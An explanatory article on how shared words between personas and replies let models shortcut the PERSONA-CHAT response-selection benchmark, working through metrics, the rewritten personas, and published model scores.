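# Word-overlap shortcuts in persona dialogue benchmarks

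## How shared words can give away the answer in a persona dialogue test

A persona dialogue benchmark tests programs that hold conversations. The program, or model, receives the conversation so far and a persona, which is a few short sentences describing a speaker, and has to pick or write what that speaker says next. A typical persona starts "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Researchers wanted such tests because a chatbot that learns from many people's conversations ends up with no consistent character, and may say it has a dog in one reply and no pets in the next. A model that can use a persona should predict that speaker's replies better with it than without it.

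Much of the research uses PERSONA-CHAT, a dataset presented in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018). To collect it, the researchers paired paid online workers and had each play an assigned persona. Zhang and colleagues were concerned that people playing a character tend to repeat words from its description, even when told not to, which lets a model find the right reply by looking for repeated words. A high score would then not show that the model connects the persona line "I have two large dogs" with a remark about muddy paws on the sofa. Later experiments tried to determine how much of the score comes from this matching and whether models can do without it.

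### Picking one reply out of 20

In the usual form of the test, the model chooses among 20 candidate replies. The correct reply is the one the human speaker actually gave at that point. The other 19 are distractors, which Zhang and colleagues drew at random from other dialogues. The model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring one is its answer. Hits@1 is the percentage of turns on which that answer is the correct reply. Random guessing would get 5%. *Dually Interactive Matching Network for Personalized Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (Gu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) uses 7,512 such turns from the test portion of PERSONA-CHAT, enough that luck should move a score near 50% by only about half a point either way.

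Hits@1 scores a correct reply ranked second the same as one ranked twentieth. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit by averaging one divided by the rank of the correct reply over all turns. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three turns give (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58, where hits@1 would be 33%. Putting 20 candidates in random order gives a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.18.

Some models write a reply word by word instead of choosing one. The usual measure for these is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words the human really used. For a text of N words,

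perplexity = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N),

where P is the probability that the model assigned to the whole text. Taking the Nth root puts short and long texts on the same scale. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, works through a toy language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it faced three equally likely words every time. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

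Shared words can also lower perplexity. If the persona mentions a season and the speaker then mentions it too, a model that merely raises the probability of every word in the persona will predict the reply better. Researchers can also run the ranking test on a model that writes replies, by ranking the 20 candidates by the probability the model assigns to each.

### Matching words by arithmetic

Word overlap means the content words that two texts share, leaving out common words such as "the" and "my". Even a very simple program can exploit it. The simplest method treats a text as a bag of words, recording which words occur and how often but not their order. It represents the text as a vector, a long list of numbers with one position for each word in the vocabulary. The positions of words that don't appear in the text are zero.

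To compare two texts, the program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It multiplies the two numbers at each position, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Word counts are never negative, so the result runs from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). If the vectors record only whether each word is present (1) or absent (0), the result is the number of shared words divided by √(a × b), where a and b are the numbers of distinct words in the two texts.

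Gu and colleagues reprint a PERSONA-CHAT dialogue that shows this. One speaker's persona includes the sentence "Autumn is my favorite season." The other speaker mentions having just come back from a club, and the first answers, rather abruptly, "This is my favorite time of the year season wise." The persona points to that reply, but almost nothing in the conversation does. After common words such as "is" and "my" are removed, the persona sentence has three words left (autumn, favorite, season) and the reply has five (favorite, time, year, season, wise). They share two, so the cosine is 2/√15, about 0.52.

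PERSONA-CHAT also contains a second version of every persona, written by other workers who were not allowed to reuse the first version's content words. The speakers saw the first version, called the original persona, and the rewrite is called the revised persona. In this case the revised sentence is "I love watching the leaves change colors." A human reader still thinks of autumn, but the sentence shares no content words with the reply, so the cosine between the two is 0.

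An invented distractor, "I love watching football", has three content words. It shares none of them with the original sentence and two with the revised one, which has five content words.

| Candidate reply | Cosine with the original sentence | Cosine with the revised sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "This is my favorite time of the year season wise." (correct) | 0.52 | 0 |
| "I love watching football" (invented distractor) | 0 | 0.52 |

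The word matcher picks the correct reply when given the original sentence and the football fan's reply when given the revised one, even though the speaker and the correct reply are the same in both cases. Using all five persona sentences narrows the margins but doesn't change which reply scores higher. With the original persona, the correct reply scores about 0.22 and the distractor scores 0.14. The distractor scores that high because another sentence in the original persona also contains "love". With the revised persona, the correct reply scores 0 and the distractor scores about 0.27.

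The figures depend on how one counts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), a study of overlap in several language tasks, uses the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the shorter text. That would give 2/3 for the autumn sentence and its reply. The study also reduces words to their dictionary forms first, so "leaf" and "leaves" count as a match.

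Practical word matchers add a weighting called tf-idf, because some shared words are better evidence than others. *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a version in which a word's weight in a text is its term frequency (tf) multiplied by its inverse document frequency (idf). Term frequency is 1 + log₁₀ of the number of times the word occurs in the text, or 0 if it does not occur. Inverse document frequency is log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. Among Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and has an idf of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all 37 and has an idf of 0.

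In a collection of small talk, "love" and "favorite" would get low weights and "frisbee" a high one, so the weighting would change both of the 0.52s in the example. The two zeros would not change, because only words that occur in both texts add to the sum. Zhang and colleagues used tf-idf cosines for their simplest baseline and combined the persona and the conversation into a single bag of words.

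### Giving related words similar numbers

A bag of words treats "autumn" and "season" as no more alike than "autumn" and "football". Learned word embeddings get around this by representing each word as a shorter list of numbers, which a program learns from the words around it in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, give the example of "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. It appears near "garlic", "rice" and "delicious", as "spinach" does, which suggests that ongchoi is a leafy green. A program that learns from such patterns places the two words close together. In one set of embeddings, the nearest neighbors of "sweet" include "honey", "candy" and "chocolate".

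With embeddings, a model could find some likeness between "season" and "leaves change colors" even though they share no words. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish similar words, such as "cat" and "dog", from merely related ones, such as "coffee" and "cup". Watching leaves change color is merely related to autumn, as something people do at that time of year. Many revised persona sentences require this kind of connection, which is harder to learn than a list of synonyms.

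A model that uses embeddings can still choose replies by matching repeated words. In the simplest kind of embedding, each word has one fixed list of numbers, so "season" is always closer to "season" than to "leaves". Starspace, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, adds up the embeddings of all the words in the persona and conversation, does the same for a candidate reply, and takes the cosine of the two sums. Words that appear in both texts raise that cosine, just as they do with a bag of words. If shared words are enough to find most of the right answers in training, there is little pressure on the model to learn anything subtler.

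*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that finds the answer to a question inside a passage. For every word of the passage, one set of features flagged exact matches with the question, and another, built from embeddings, could link "car" with "vehicle". The full program scored 78.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the words of the predicted answer agree with those of the true one. Removing either set of features lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing both lowered it by 19.4. Either kind of match could therefore largely make up for the loss of the other, so a good score from a program that has both is weak evidence that it relies on meaning.

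### Why random distractors make the shortcut strong

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the positions stopped following the pattern, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Scores on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, since sorting by position and sorting by shape give the same answers there.

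The original personas have the same defect as those first pictures. Choosing the reply that repeats the persona's words often leads to the same candidate as choosing what this person would say. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, since Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to ordinary regularities in the world. For example, image classifiers use grass to recognize cows because cows mostly stand on grass. Similarly, people who like autumn say "season", so the overlap is real evidence about who is speaking, and a human judge would use it too. It becomes a problem when researchers take the score as a measure of something wider.

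How much the overlap gives away depends on the wrong replies. A random distractor comes from another conversation, whose speaker was usually playing a different persona and had no reason to mention turtles, frisbee or Bora Bora (all in the autumn lover's original persona). Suppose, as an invented example, that the correct reply repeats a distinctive persona word on one turn in three and that no distractor ever does. A program that matches words without using their meaning could pick the repeating reply when there is one and otherwise guess among the 20 candidates. It would be right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/20 of the time, or about 37%, which is roughly seven times chance.

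Real distractors sometimes share a word with the persona by accident. If each of the 19 has an independent 2% chance of doing so, none does on 68% of turns; if the chance is 10%, none does on only 14%. Tf-idf helps the matcher handle these accidental matches by giving common words less weight. Many people in these dialogues love something, so a match on "love" counts for little, while a match on "turtle" counts for more because hardly anyone mentions one. Distractors chosen to share words with the persona or the conversation would remove much of the matcher's advantage, and some later tests choose them for that reason.

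Gu and colleagues removed the part of their model that compares candidate replies with the conversation, leaving only the comparison with the original persona. The model still ranked the correct reply first among 20 candidates on 48.8% of turns, so the persona alone was often enough to identify the answer. Word overlap may not account for all of this, because the model used embeddings and learned from more than 65,000 training turns, so it could also have picked up related meanings.

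Zhang and colleagues had a precedent in mind, the question-answering dataset SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) had workers write questions with a Wikipedia passage in front of them. The workers were told to avoid the passage's words, but *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) found that, on average, 49% of a question's content words also occur in its passage. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) reports that models tend to do worse on SQuAD questions that share less wording with their passage.

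## PERSONA-CHAT, 2018: rewriting the personas and testing models on them

Zhang and colleagues built PERSONA-CHAT with workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small online tasks. One group of workers invented the personas, a new group rewrote them, and pairs of workers then held conversations in character.

The first group wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five sentences of no more than 15 words. Their only example was the vegetarian who likes swimming. The researchers set aside 100 personas for tuning the models and another 100 for the final test. These personas do not appear in the training data, so a model cannot score well by memorizing which replies go with which persona.

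For the conversations, each worker received a random original persona, different from the partner's, and a short instruction to chat naturally and get to know the other person. In an early trial, workers talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. A message could have at most 15 words, and each speaker had to take at least six to eight turns. The final dataset has 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances, about 15 per dialogue. The July 2018 conference paper reports slightly higher counts (10,981 and 164,356) but the same scores.

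The researchers also told the speakers not to copy their personas into their messages, and the chat software showed an error message if it detected copying by string matching. This stopped speakers from pasting in persona sentences but let through a lot of shared vocabulary. In a dialogue that Zhang and colleagues print, one speaker's persona includes "I have four children" and "I love watching Game of Thrones." That speaker's second message mentions being about to watch Game of Thrones with the children. The partner, whose persona likes to eat Cheetos, soon brings up Cheetos.

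Game of Thrones and Cheetos have no other everyday names, so a speaker who wants to mention them has to repeat the persona's words. A stricter filter on the messages would have made the conversations less natural. Zhang and colleagues kept the conversations as they were and rewrote the personas.

### Three ways to rewrite a persona sentence

The workers who rewrote the personas did not have to keep the exact meaning. Their instructions asked for "a related characteristic that the same person may have", which could be a rephrasing, a generalization or a specialization of the original sentence. Zhang and colleagues did not label individual sentences by type, but their examples are easy to sort:

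| Kind of revision | Original sentence | Revised sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I love the beach." | "there is nothing like a day at the seashore" |
| Generalization | "My father worked for Ford." | "My dad worked in the car industry" |
| Specialization | "I like basketball" | "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan" |

Some revisions change a persona's meaning as well as its wording. For example, one changes liking basketball to being a fan of Michael Jordan, but many people like basketball without being fans of his.

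If a worker reused a content word, the software gave a warning and asked for another wording. "My dad was employed by Ford" would not pass, because it repeats "Ford". The check seems to have compared each new sentence only with the sentence it replaced. The persona that begins "I love the beach" also contains "I just got my nails done", which a worker turned into "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis." The word "love" therefore occurs in both versions of the persona, in different places. (It is also possible that the software counted "love" as a common word and ignored it.)

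The check compared the revised personas with the originals, not with the conversations. Suppose the speaker with the father at Ford says "my dad built cars" (an invented example). That reply shares no content word with the original sentence, but it shares "dad" with the revised one, and "car" too if singular and plural count as a match. Zhang and colleagues describe the revised personas as having no word overlap, which is a fair description of the two versions of a sentence, but the revised personas and the replies can still share words by chance.

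### The tf-idf baseline

The tf-idf word matcher appears in the results as the IR (information retrieval) baseline. The paper describes it as a program that finds the most similar message in the training data and outputs the reply that followed it. This description doesn't explain how the program picks one of 20 given candidates.

Zhang and colleagues released their data and code in ParlAI, a collection of open-source tools for dialogue research, and its documentation is clearer on this point. According to ParlAI's *IR Baseline* page, when a task comes with candidate replies, the program ranks them by their similarity to the input message. Lightrun's *TF-IDF IR Baseline model performance on bAbI_dialog* reproduces a December 2017 exchange in which one of ParlAI's maintainers similarly said that the program selects the most similar candidate by word overlap.

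So the baseline most likely combines the words of the conversation and the persona, compares them with each of the 20 candidates, and picks the most similar one.

Without a persona, this program had a hits@1 of 21.4%, about four times chance, because replies often repeat words from the conversation itself. Its score rose to 41.0% with the original persona but was 20.7% with the revised one, slightly lower than with no persona. The program cannot connect "beach" with "seashore", so the 19.6 points it gained from the original personas must come from repeated words. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the original personas reveal many of the answers.

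### Starspace: adding all the words together

Starspace sums the word embeddings in the query to get a vector q, and does the same for each candidate reply to get c. The candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, sim(q, c).

The embeddings come from training on this same task. For each training turn, the program takes the real reply c and several wrong replies drawn at random. It computes a penalty for each wrong reply c⁻, which in its usual form is

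penalty = max(0, m − sim(q, c) + sim(q, c⁻)),

where m is a fixed margin. If m is 0.2, the real reply scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, the penalty is 0.1, and the program adjusts the embeddings to move the two scores apart. If the wrong reply scores only 0.2, the penalty is zero and nothing changes.

So when repeated words already put the real reply ahead by the full margin, that comparison doesn't change the program or move "season" closer to "leaves".

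Like the tf-idf baseline, Starspace combines the persona and the conversation into one query. A five-sentence persona can easily contain more words than the last few messages, and most of its words are irrelevant to the next reply. Starspace cannot give the persona's words less weight than the conversation's, because a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

### Profile Memory: weighting the persona sentences

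The Profile Memory network keeps the persona sentences separate and gives more weight to those that resemble the conversation. This kind of weighting is called attention. Here q is the sum of the embeddings for the conversation alone, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the corresponding sums for the persona sentences. The model computes

q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢpᵢ, with sᵢ = e^sim(q, pᵢ) / Σⱼ e^sim(q, pⱼ).

The second formula, softmax, turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then ranks the candidates by sim(q⁺, c).

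One persona in the dataset describes someone who has two large dogs, loves playing frisbee, eats sardines for breakfast, just had surgery and never finished high school. Suppose the partner asks about pets, and the cosines between the conversation and the persona's five sentences are 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 (invented values). Their exponentials are 1.82, 1.22, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 6.04. Dividing by that sum gives the sentence about dogs a weight of 30%, the one about frisbee 20%, and the other three about 17% each.

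A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with five sentences the attention formula can never give one of them more than 65% of the weight. Irrelevant sentences therefore always keep some weight.

If there is no persona, nothing is added to q and the model is the same as Starspace. Zhang and colleagues also represented text the same way in both models and trained them with the same loss, so a difference between the models' scores should come from how each one handles the persona.

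The key-value version of Profile Memory adds a second lookup. It compares q⁺ with conversations from the training data (the keys) and adds a weighted mix of the replies that followed them (the values). If people in the training data usually answered a question about work by naming a job, candidates that name a job will score higher. Training with so many pairs would have been very slow, so the researchers trained the ordinary Profile Memory network and added the second lookup only at test time.

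### How much of the gain survived

Two quantities make the results easier to compare. The persona gain is a model's hits@1 with a persona minus its hits@1 without one. The retained gain is the share of that improvement that remains after the rewriting:

retained gain = (hits@1 with revised persona − hits@1 with none) / (hits@1 with original persona − hits@1 with none).

A model that did equally well with either version would have a retained gain of 100%. If revised personas were no better than no persona at all, it would be 0%, and if they made the model worse it would be negative. For Profile Memory, the calculation is (35.4 − 31.8)/(50.9 − 31.8) = 3.6/19.1, or about 19%. Zhang and colleagues did not report this ratio, but it follows from their hits@1 scores:

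| Model | No persona | Original persona | Revised persona | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tf-idf baseline | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% | −4% |
| Starspace | 31.8% | 49.1% | 32.2% | 2% |
| Profile Memory | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% | 19% |
| Key-value Profile Memory | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% | 1% |

The persona scores for Starspace and the two memory networks come from models that the researchers trained on revised personas; models trained on the original ones did worse. The words in the revised personas mostly did not recur in the replies, yet the models trained on them still gained 16 to 19 points when tested with the original personas, whose words did recur. That gain is not much less than the 19.6 points that the tf-idf baseline gained by matching words alone.

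Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. On a test of this size, chance typically shifts the difference between two scores near 30% by about three-quarters of a point. Starspace's gain of 0.4 points with revised personas, the key-value model's gain of 0.2 and the tf-idf baseline's loss of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Profile Memory's gain of 3.6 points is too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation. However, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the calculation suggests because many turns share the same 100 test personas.

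A low retained gain can come from a strong starting point as well as from poor use of the persona. The key-value model's retained gain was only 1%, but with revised personas it scored 35.1%, almost the same as Profile Memory's 35.4%. Its retained gain is so much lower because it scored 34.9% without a persona, against Profile Memory's 31.8%. The lookup in past conversations already added three points, and the revised persona added almost nothing more, perhaps because both kinds of information help on the same turns.

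### Why attention might help

Starspace and Profile Memory scored the same without a persona, but Profile Memory scored 3.2 points higher with revised personas. Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to Profile Memory's attention mechanism, which probably helps by giving more weight to the persona sentences relevant to the conversation. When the conversation turns to pets, for example, the sentence about dogs would count for more than the sentences about surgery and sardines.

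This should matter more when the words do not match. Repeating a rare word like "frisbee" can raise a reply's score even if the query contains 30 irrelevant words. The similarity between the embeddings of "beach" and "seashore" is usually weaker, so irrelevant words can outweigh it more easily. Profile Memory led Starspace by only 1.8 points with the original personas, which is consistent with this.

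But the formula suggests another explanation. Profile Memory's attention weights add up to 1, so the whole persona contributes about as much to the query as one average sentence, whereas Starspace includes all five sentences at full weight. The persona would therefore distort the query less in Profile Memory even if every sentence had the same weight.

Another experiment in the paper helps separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the conversation partner's persona instead of the speaker's own. The partner's persona is the same length but mostly unrelated to the speaker, so this experiment shows roughly how much the extra text itself lowers the scores. The scores below are all for revised personas, and the last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

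| Model | No persona | Partner's persona | Speaker's own persona | Own minus partner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tf-idf baseline | 21.4% | 18.1% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Starspace | 31.8% | 26.1% | 32.2% | 6.1 |
| Profile Memory | 31.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 6.0 |
| Key-value Profile Memory | 34.9% | 28.9% | 35.1% | 6.2 |

Giving the models the partner's persona lowered Starspace's score by 5.7 points and Profile Memory's by only 2.4. Both models scored about six points higher with the speaker's own revised persona than with the partner's. On this evidence, Profile Memory was no better than Starspace at connecting differently worded sentences. Its main advantage was that unhelpful persona text lowered its score less.

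The comparison is imperfect because a partner's persona isn't neutral filler. It can pull a model toward things the partner would say, and it can also help when the speaker is responding to the partner's interests. Still, the comparison suggests that Starspace's retained gain of 2% understates how much the model used the revised personas. The gain is measured from the score without a persona, so any harm from the extra text offsets the benefit of the persona. Starspace may have benefited somewhat from the revised personas and lost about as much to the extra text.

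The tf-idf baseline also did 2.6 points better with the speaker's own revised persona than with the partner's. It can only match words, so the revised personas probably still shared some vocabulary with the correct replies, as one would expect when the check did not cover the conversations. Even the six points are therefore not all due to meaning.

### Models that write their own replies

Zhang and colleagues also tested two models that write replies word by word. The first, Seq2Seq, reads the input one word at a time with a type of neural network called an LSTM and generates a reply from the resulting list of numbers. The researchers included the persona by putting it before the conversation. The second model, a generative version of Profile Memory, stores each persona sentence separately, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It computes new attention weights over these sentences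 for every word it writes. Without a persona, it is identical to Seq2Seq.

The generative Profile Memory model had a perplexity (lower is better) of 38.08 without a persona, 34.54 with the original persona, and 38.21 with the revised one. The original persona raised the probability the model gave to each word of the real reply by about 10% on average (as a geometric mean), and the revised persona gave no improvement.

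The same model's hits@1 was 9.2% with no persona, 12.5% with the original and 10.8% with the revised one, so it kept almost half of its gain in ranking but none of its gain in perplexity. The two measures can differ because perplexity depends on the probability of every word in the real reply, while hits@1 depends only on whether that reply ranks above the other 19 candidates. A revised persona could make all 20 candidates a little less probable and still favor the right one. The hits@1 gains are also small, at 3.3 and 1.6 points, so the proportion retained is an unreliable estimate.

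Seq2Seq got worse with either kind of persona. Its perplexity rose to 40.53 with the original persona and 40.65 with the revised one, and its hits@1 fell to 8.4% and 8.2%. Since neither persona produced a gain, a retained gain would be meaningless here. The model did not learn to use a persona placed before the conversation, even when the persona contained the exact words of the reply.

Both models ranked candidates far worse than Starspace, which scored 31.8% without a persona. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ranking models train on this task. A model that predicts words well one at a time may still give poor estimates of how likely a whole sentence is.

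The researchers therefore had workers chat with some of the models as well, in 100 conversations for each setup. Afterwards the workers rated the conversation from 1 to 5 and guessed which of two personas their partner had been playing. They guessed right 81% of the time when the key-value model had a persona and 59% when it had none, compared with 95% for human partners. With a persona, the model's average consistency rating rose only from 3.36 to 3.44, which could easily be chance given how much the ratings varied, and its rating for how engaging it was fell from 3.88 to 3.50. The persona clearly affected what the model said. But a worker can choose between two personas by remembering that the partner mentioned soccer, so a model that only repeats words from its persona would do well on this test too.

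Anyone who wants to rerun these experiments needs an old version of the software. According to ParlAI's *PersonaChat* page, the developers archived the project in August 2020 and removed the Profile Memory model from the current code. The dataset, with both versions of every persona, is still available.

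## What a lower score on rewritten personas does and does not show

Scores fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues replaced the original personas with revised ones, which suggests that the models had been matching words. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), the report on a competition that used an extended version of PERSONA-CHAT, presents the revised personas as a way to measure how much models depend on word overlap. Gu and colleagues were more cautious in their 2019 paper, giving the smaller number of shared words as only "one possible reason" why revised personas are harder to use.

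Neither paper spells out the argument, but it has to go roughly like this:

1. The revised persona points to the correct reply as well as the original persona did.
2. Apart from the shared words, the rewriting changed nothing that matters.
3. So a model that does worse with the revised persona was relying on shared words.

Both premises are partly false, and the published examples are enough to show it.

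### What the rewriting did to the meaning

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues call the revised persona a "word-distinct paraphrase" of the original, but in their instructions they had asked only for a related characteristic.

Three papers together print 27 different revision pairs. Zhang and colleagues give 12, Gu and colleagues give 10, and Lee, Oh and Lee (2023), in *P5*, add five more. The table below lists shortened versions of all 27, sorted by how each revision affected the meaning.

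| Meaning | Pairs | Original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly kept | 11 | loves the beach → nothing like a day at the seashore; father has a car dealership → father sells vehicles; mother is a medical doctor → mother is a physician; very shy → not a social person; bought a new house → purchased a home; likes to dance at the club → finds dancing at the nightclub fun; posts selfies → puts pictures online; loves to meet new people → likes getting friends; accountant → "bean counter"; single mother of two boys → raising sons alone; likes hiking → enjoys nature walks |
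| Detail lost | 10 | just got nails done → loves to pamper herself; computer science degree → went to school to work with technology; builds model spaceships → enjoys working with hands; father worked for Ford → father worked in the car industry; runs a dog obedience school → enjoys animals; has a turtle named Timothy → reptiles make good pets; favorite sport is ultimate frisbee → loves to run around; parents live in Bora Bora → family lives on an island; lives in Ohio → is from the north; drives a Honda Civic → owns a small car |
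| New detail added | 6 | likes basketball → Michael Jordan fan; favorite animal is the horse → into equestrian sports; plays fantasy video games → favorite genre is RPGs (role-playing games); on a diet → needs to lose weight; sweet tooth → enjoys chocolate; favorite season is autumn → loves watching the leaves change colors |

Some of these pairs could go in a different row. "Raising sons" leaves out the number of sons, and the nails sentence drops the nails but also adds a regular habit. The researchers also picked the pairs as illustrations, and 25 of the 27 come from just five personas, so the proportions in the whole dataset could be quite different. Even this fairly generous sorting leaves more than half of the pairs outside the top row.

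Lost detail matters because the model has to pick one reply out of 20. Suppose the correct reply is "I finally finished my Star Trek model" and one of the distractors is "I knitted a scarf this weekend" (both invented). The original persona mentions model spaceships, so it points to the first reply. The rewritten persona, "I enjoy working with my hands", fits both, so even someone who understood it perfectly would have to guess.

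An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They took a model that had learned to choose replies without personas and scored 72.4% on PERSONA-CHAT. They then adjusted each candidate reply's score by adding the reply's similarity to the closest persona sentence. A pretrained model computed this similarity from whole-sentence embeddings, which should reflect meaning as well as wording. Adding it raised hits@1 by 4.0 points with the original personas and by 0.8 points with the revised ones.

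Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the many original sentences that repeat words from the reply. They may well be right, since sentences that share words tend to get similar embeddings. But even a perfect measure of meaning would give the rewritten personas a lower score, because building model spaceships is more similar to finishing a Star Trek model than enjoying working with one's hands is.

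### The speakers never saw the revised personas

The people who wrote the dialogues saw the original personas. One speaker writes "Me an timothy watched tv" because the original persona includes a turtle with that name. A writer given only "Reptiles make good pets" would have had no reason to mention Timothy. The workers who rewrote the personas did not see the dialogues, so any connection between a revised persona and a reply comes through the original persona.

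This limits how useful a revised persona can be. Call the original persona O, the revised one V and the reply R. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(R; V) ≤ I(R; O),

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if the rewriting kept everything in the original that bears on the reply.

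The same limit applies to hits@1. An ideal reader with the original persona could always rewrite it the way the workers did and choose a reply from the rewritten version alone, so having the original can't make the reader do worse on average and will often help. Even a model that understands everything and never matches words should therefore be expected to score lower on rewritten personas.

The expected drop depends on how often people's replies draw on their personas. In *DeepCopy*, Yavuz, Chao and colleagues (2019) had three raters look at 100 real replies from the ConvAI2 version of the data. They found a fact from the persona in 49% of the replies. Another 27% contained a fact that was not in the persona, and the rest contained no fact. With a sample of 100, the 49% could easily be off by five points.

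Suppose an ideal reader finds all of those 49% with the original persona, but only half of them when the rewriting has removed a detail. If rewriting removes a detail as often as it does in the table (10 of 27 pairs), the reader loses 0.49 × 10/27 × 0.5, or about 9 points. Profile Memory lost 15.5 points. The calculation ignores the help the conversation gives, and the 50% figure is a guess. So 9 points isn't a serious estimate, but it suggests that lost detail could explain a good part of the drop.

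### What else the rewriting changed

Revised personas are about as long as the originals. Zhao, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *A Document-grounded Matching Network for Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, report that original persona sentences average 7.33 words and revised ones 7.32, with the same number of sentences in each persona. Added text therefore does not explain the lower scores on revised personas.

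Some of the new wording is harder than the original, though. "Bean counter" is a good paraphrase of "accountant" but much rarer, and a model trained only on PERSONA-CHAT may have had almost no exposure to it. In a dialogue that Lee and colleagues print, the accountant says that "numbers are my world at my day job". This reply shares no content word with either version of the persona sentence. A model could have learned that accountants work with numbers and still fail to connect the reply with bean counting. Its score would then drop because of a vocabulary gap, even though it had used the meaning of the original sentence.

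The rewriting also left some word overlap, even between an original sentence and its revision. Zhang and colleagues give an acceptable revision of "My father worked for Ford" that repeats "worked". Another worker changed "dance" to "dancing" and did not have to try again.

More importantly, the software never compared the revised personas with the conversations, and sometimes a revision contains a word from the reply that the original lacked. In the dialogue from Gu and colleagues, the speaker with the sweet tooth wants "chocolate cake", and "chocolate" is only in the revised persona. The accountant mentions "two amazing sons" and later "my car, sally". The original persona has "boys" and "honda civic", while the revised one has "sons" and "car". The rewriting created word matches in these turns, but it also removed some. The reply about the sons contains "ohio" and "mom", which are only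 in the original.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the content words that replies share with the revised personas. The closest measurement is in *PersonalityChat* (Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues, 2024), which measures the longest run of consecutive words that a persona sentence shares with the conversation. In PERSONA-CHAT, this run averages 1.76 words over a whole dialogue and 1.23 within a single turn. In dialogues that ChatGPT wrote from PERSONA-CHAT personas, the averages are 3.38 and 2.0.

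The human speakers seldom copied whole phrases, as expected, since the chat software checked for copying. But a one-word match may be only "I" or "my", and Lotfi and colleagues do not state whether they used the original or the revised personas, so we can't tell from their figures how many content words the speakers reused.

The tf-idf baseline gives a rough indirect measure of useful word overlap, since it relies only on shared words. With the original personas, it scored 41.0% when given the speaker's own persona and 18.1% when given the partner's, a difference of 22.9 points. With the revised personas, the difference was 2.6 points. By this measure, about a ninth of the useful overlap remained after the rewriting.

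### How much the persona gives away by itself

Another way to study the original personas is to remove the conversation. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Partner Matters!*, gave three models only a persona and the 20 candidate replies. HRE, the simplest, turns each text into a single vector and compares the vectors. IMN, a matching network, compares the texts word by word. BERT, a pretrained model, processes the persona and a reply together.

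| Model | Hits@1 with only the speaker's own persona | Hits@1 with only the partner's persona |
|---|---|---|
| HRE | 23.9% | 8.7% |
| IMN | 48.8% | 19.3% |
| BERT | 50.6% | 20.6% |

IMN and BERT scored about ten times better than chance without seeing any of the conversation. Even with the partner's persona, scores were about four times chance, probably because people ask about each other's interests. In the dialogue about Game of Thrones, for instance, one speaker asks "How old are your children?", and only the partner's persona mentions children.

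The scores of 48.8% and 50.6% show how informative the original persona is, but not whether the information comes from its words or its meaning, so neither figure measures the size of the shortcut. IMN did twice as well as HRE, which is consistent with word matching because IMN can match a word in the reply to the same word in the persona. But comparing word by word would also help a model pair "beach" with "seashore", so IMN's advantage could also come from matching meaning.

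The small gap between IMN and BERT when they had only the persona is ambiguous in the same way. BERT was 1.8 points ahead, compared with 6.9 points when the models had only the conversation (70.7% against 63.8%). Perhaps BERT's wider knowledge of language adds little when matching words is enough.

The ratings by Yavuz and colleagues suggest a duller explanation. A model that found every reply containing a persona fact and guessed on all the others would score 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.05, or about 52%. IMN and BERT may both be close to the most that a persona alone allows. (The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because a persona can also help to rule out distractors.)

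*Partner Matters!* reports this test only for the original personas, so the next step would be to run it with the revised ones. If BERT's score fell close to 5%, the revised personas would be nearly useless without a conversation. A score of, say, 35% would mean that BERT could still use them to identify many replies, and the tf-idf baseline could show how much of that score comes from the remaining word overlap.

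### Why the drop is still evidence

These objections do not affect the result for the tf-idf baseline, which lost its entire gain after the rewriting. The baseline cannot use meaning, so its result does not depend on whether the revisions preserved the meaning of the personas. The original personas contained a strong word cue, and the rewriting removed most of it.

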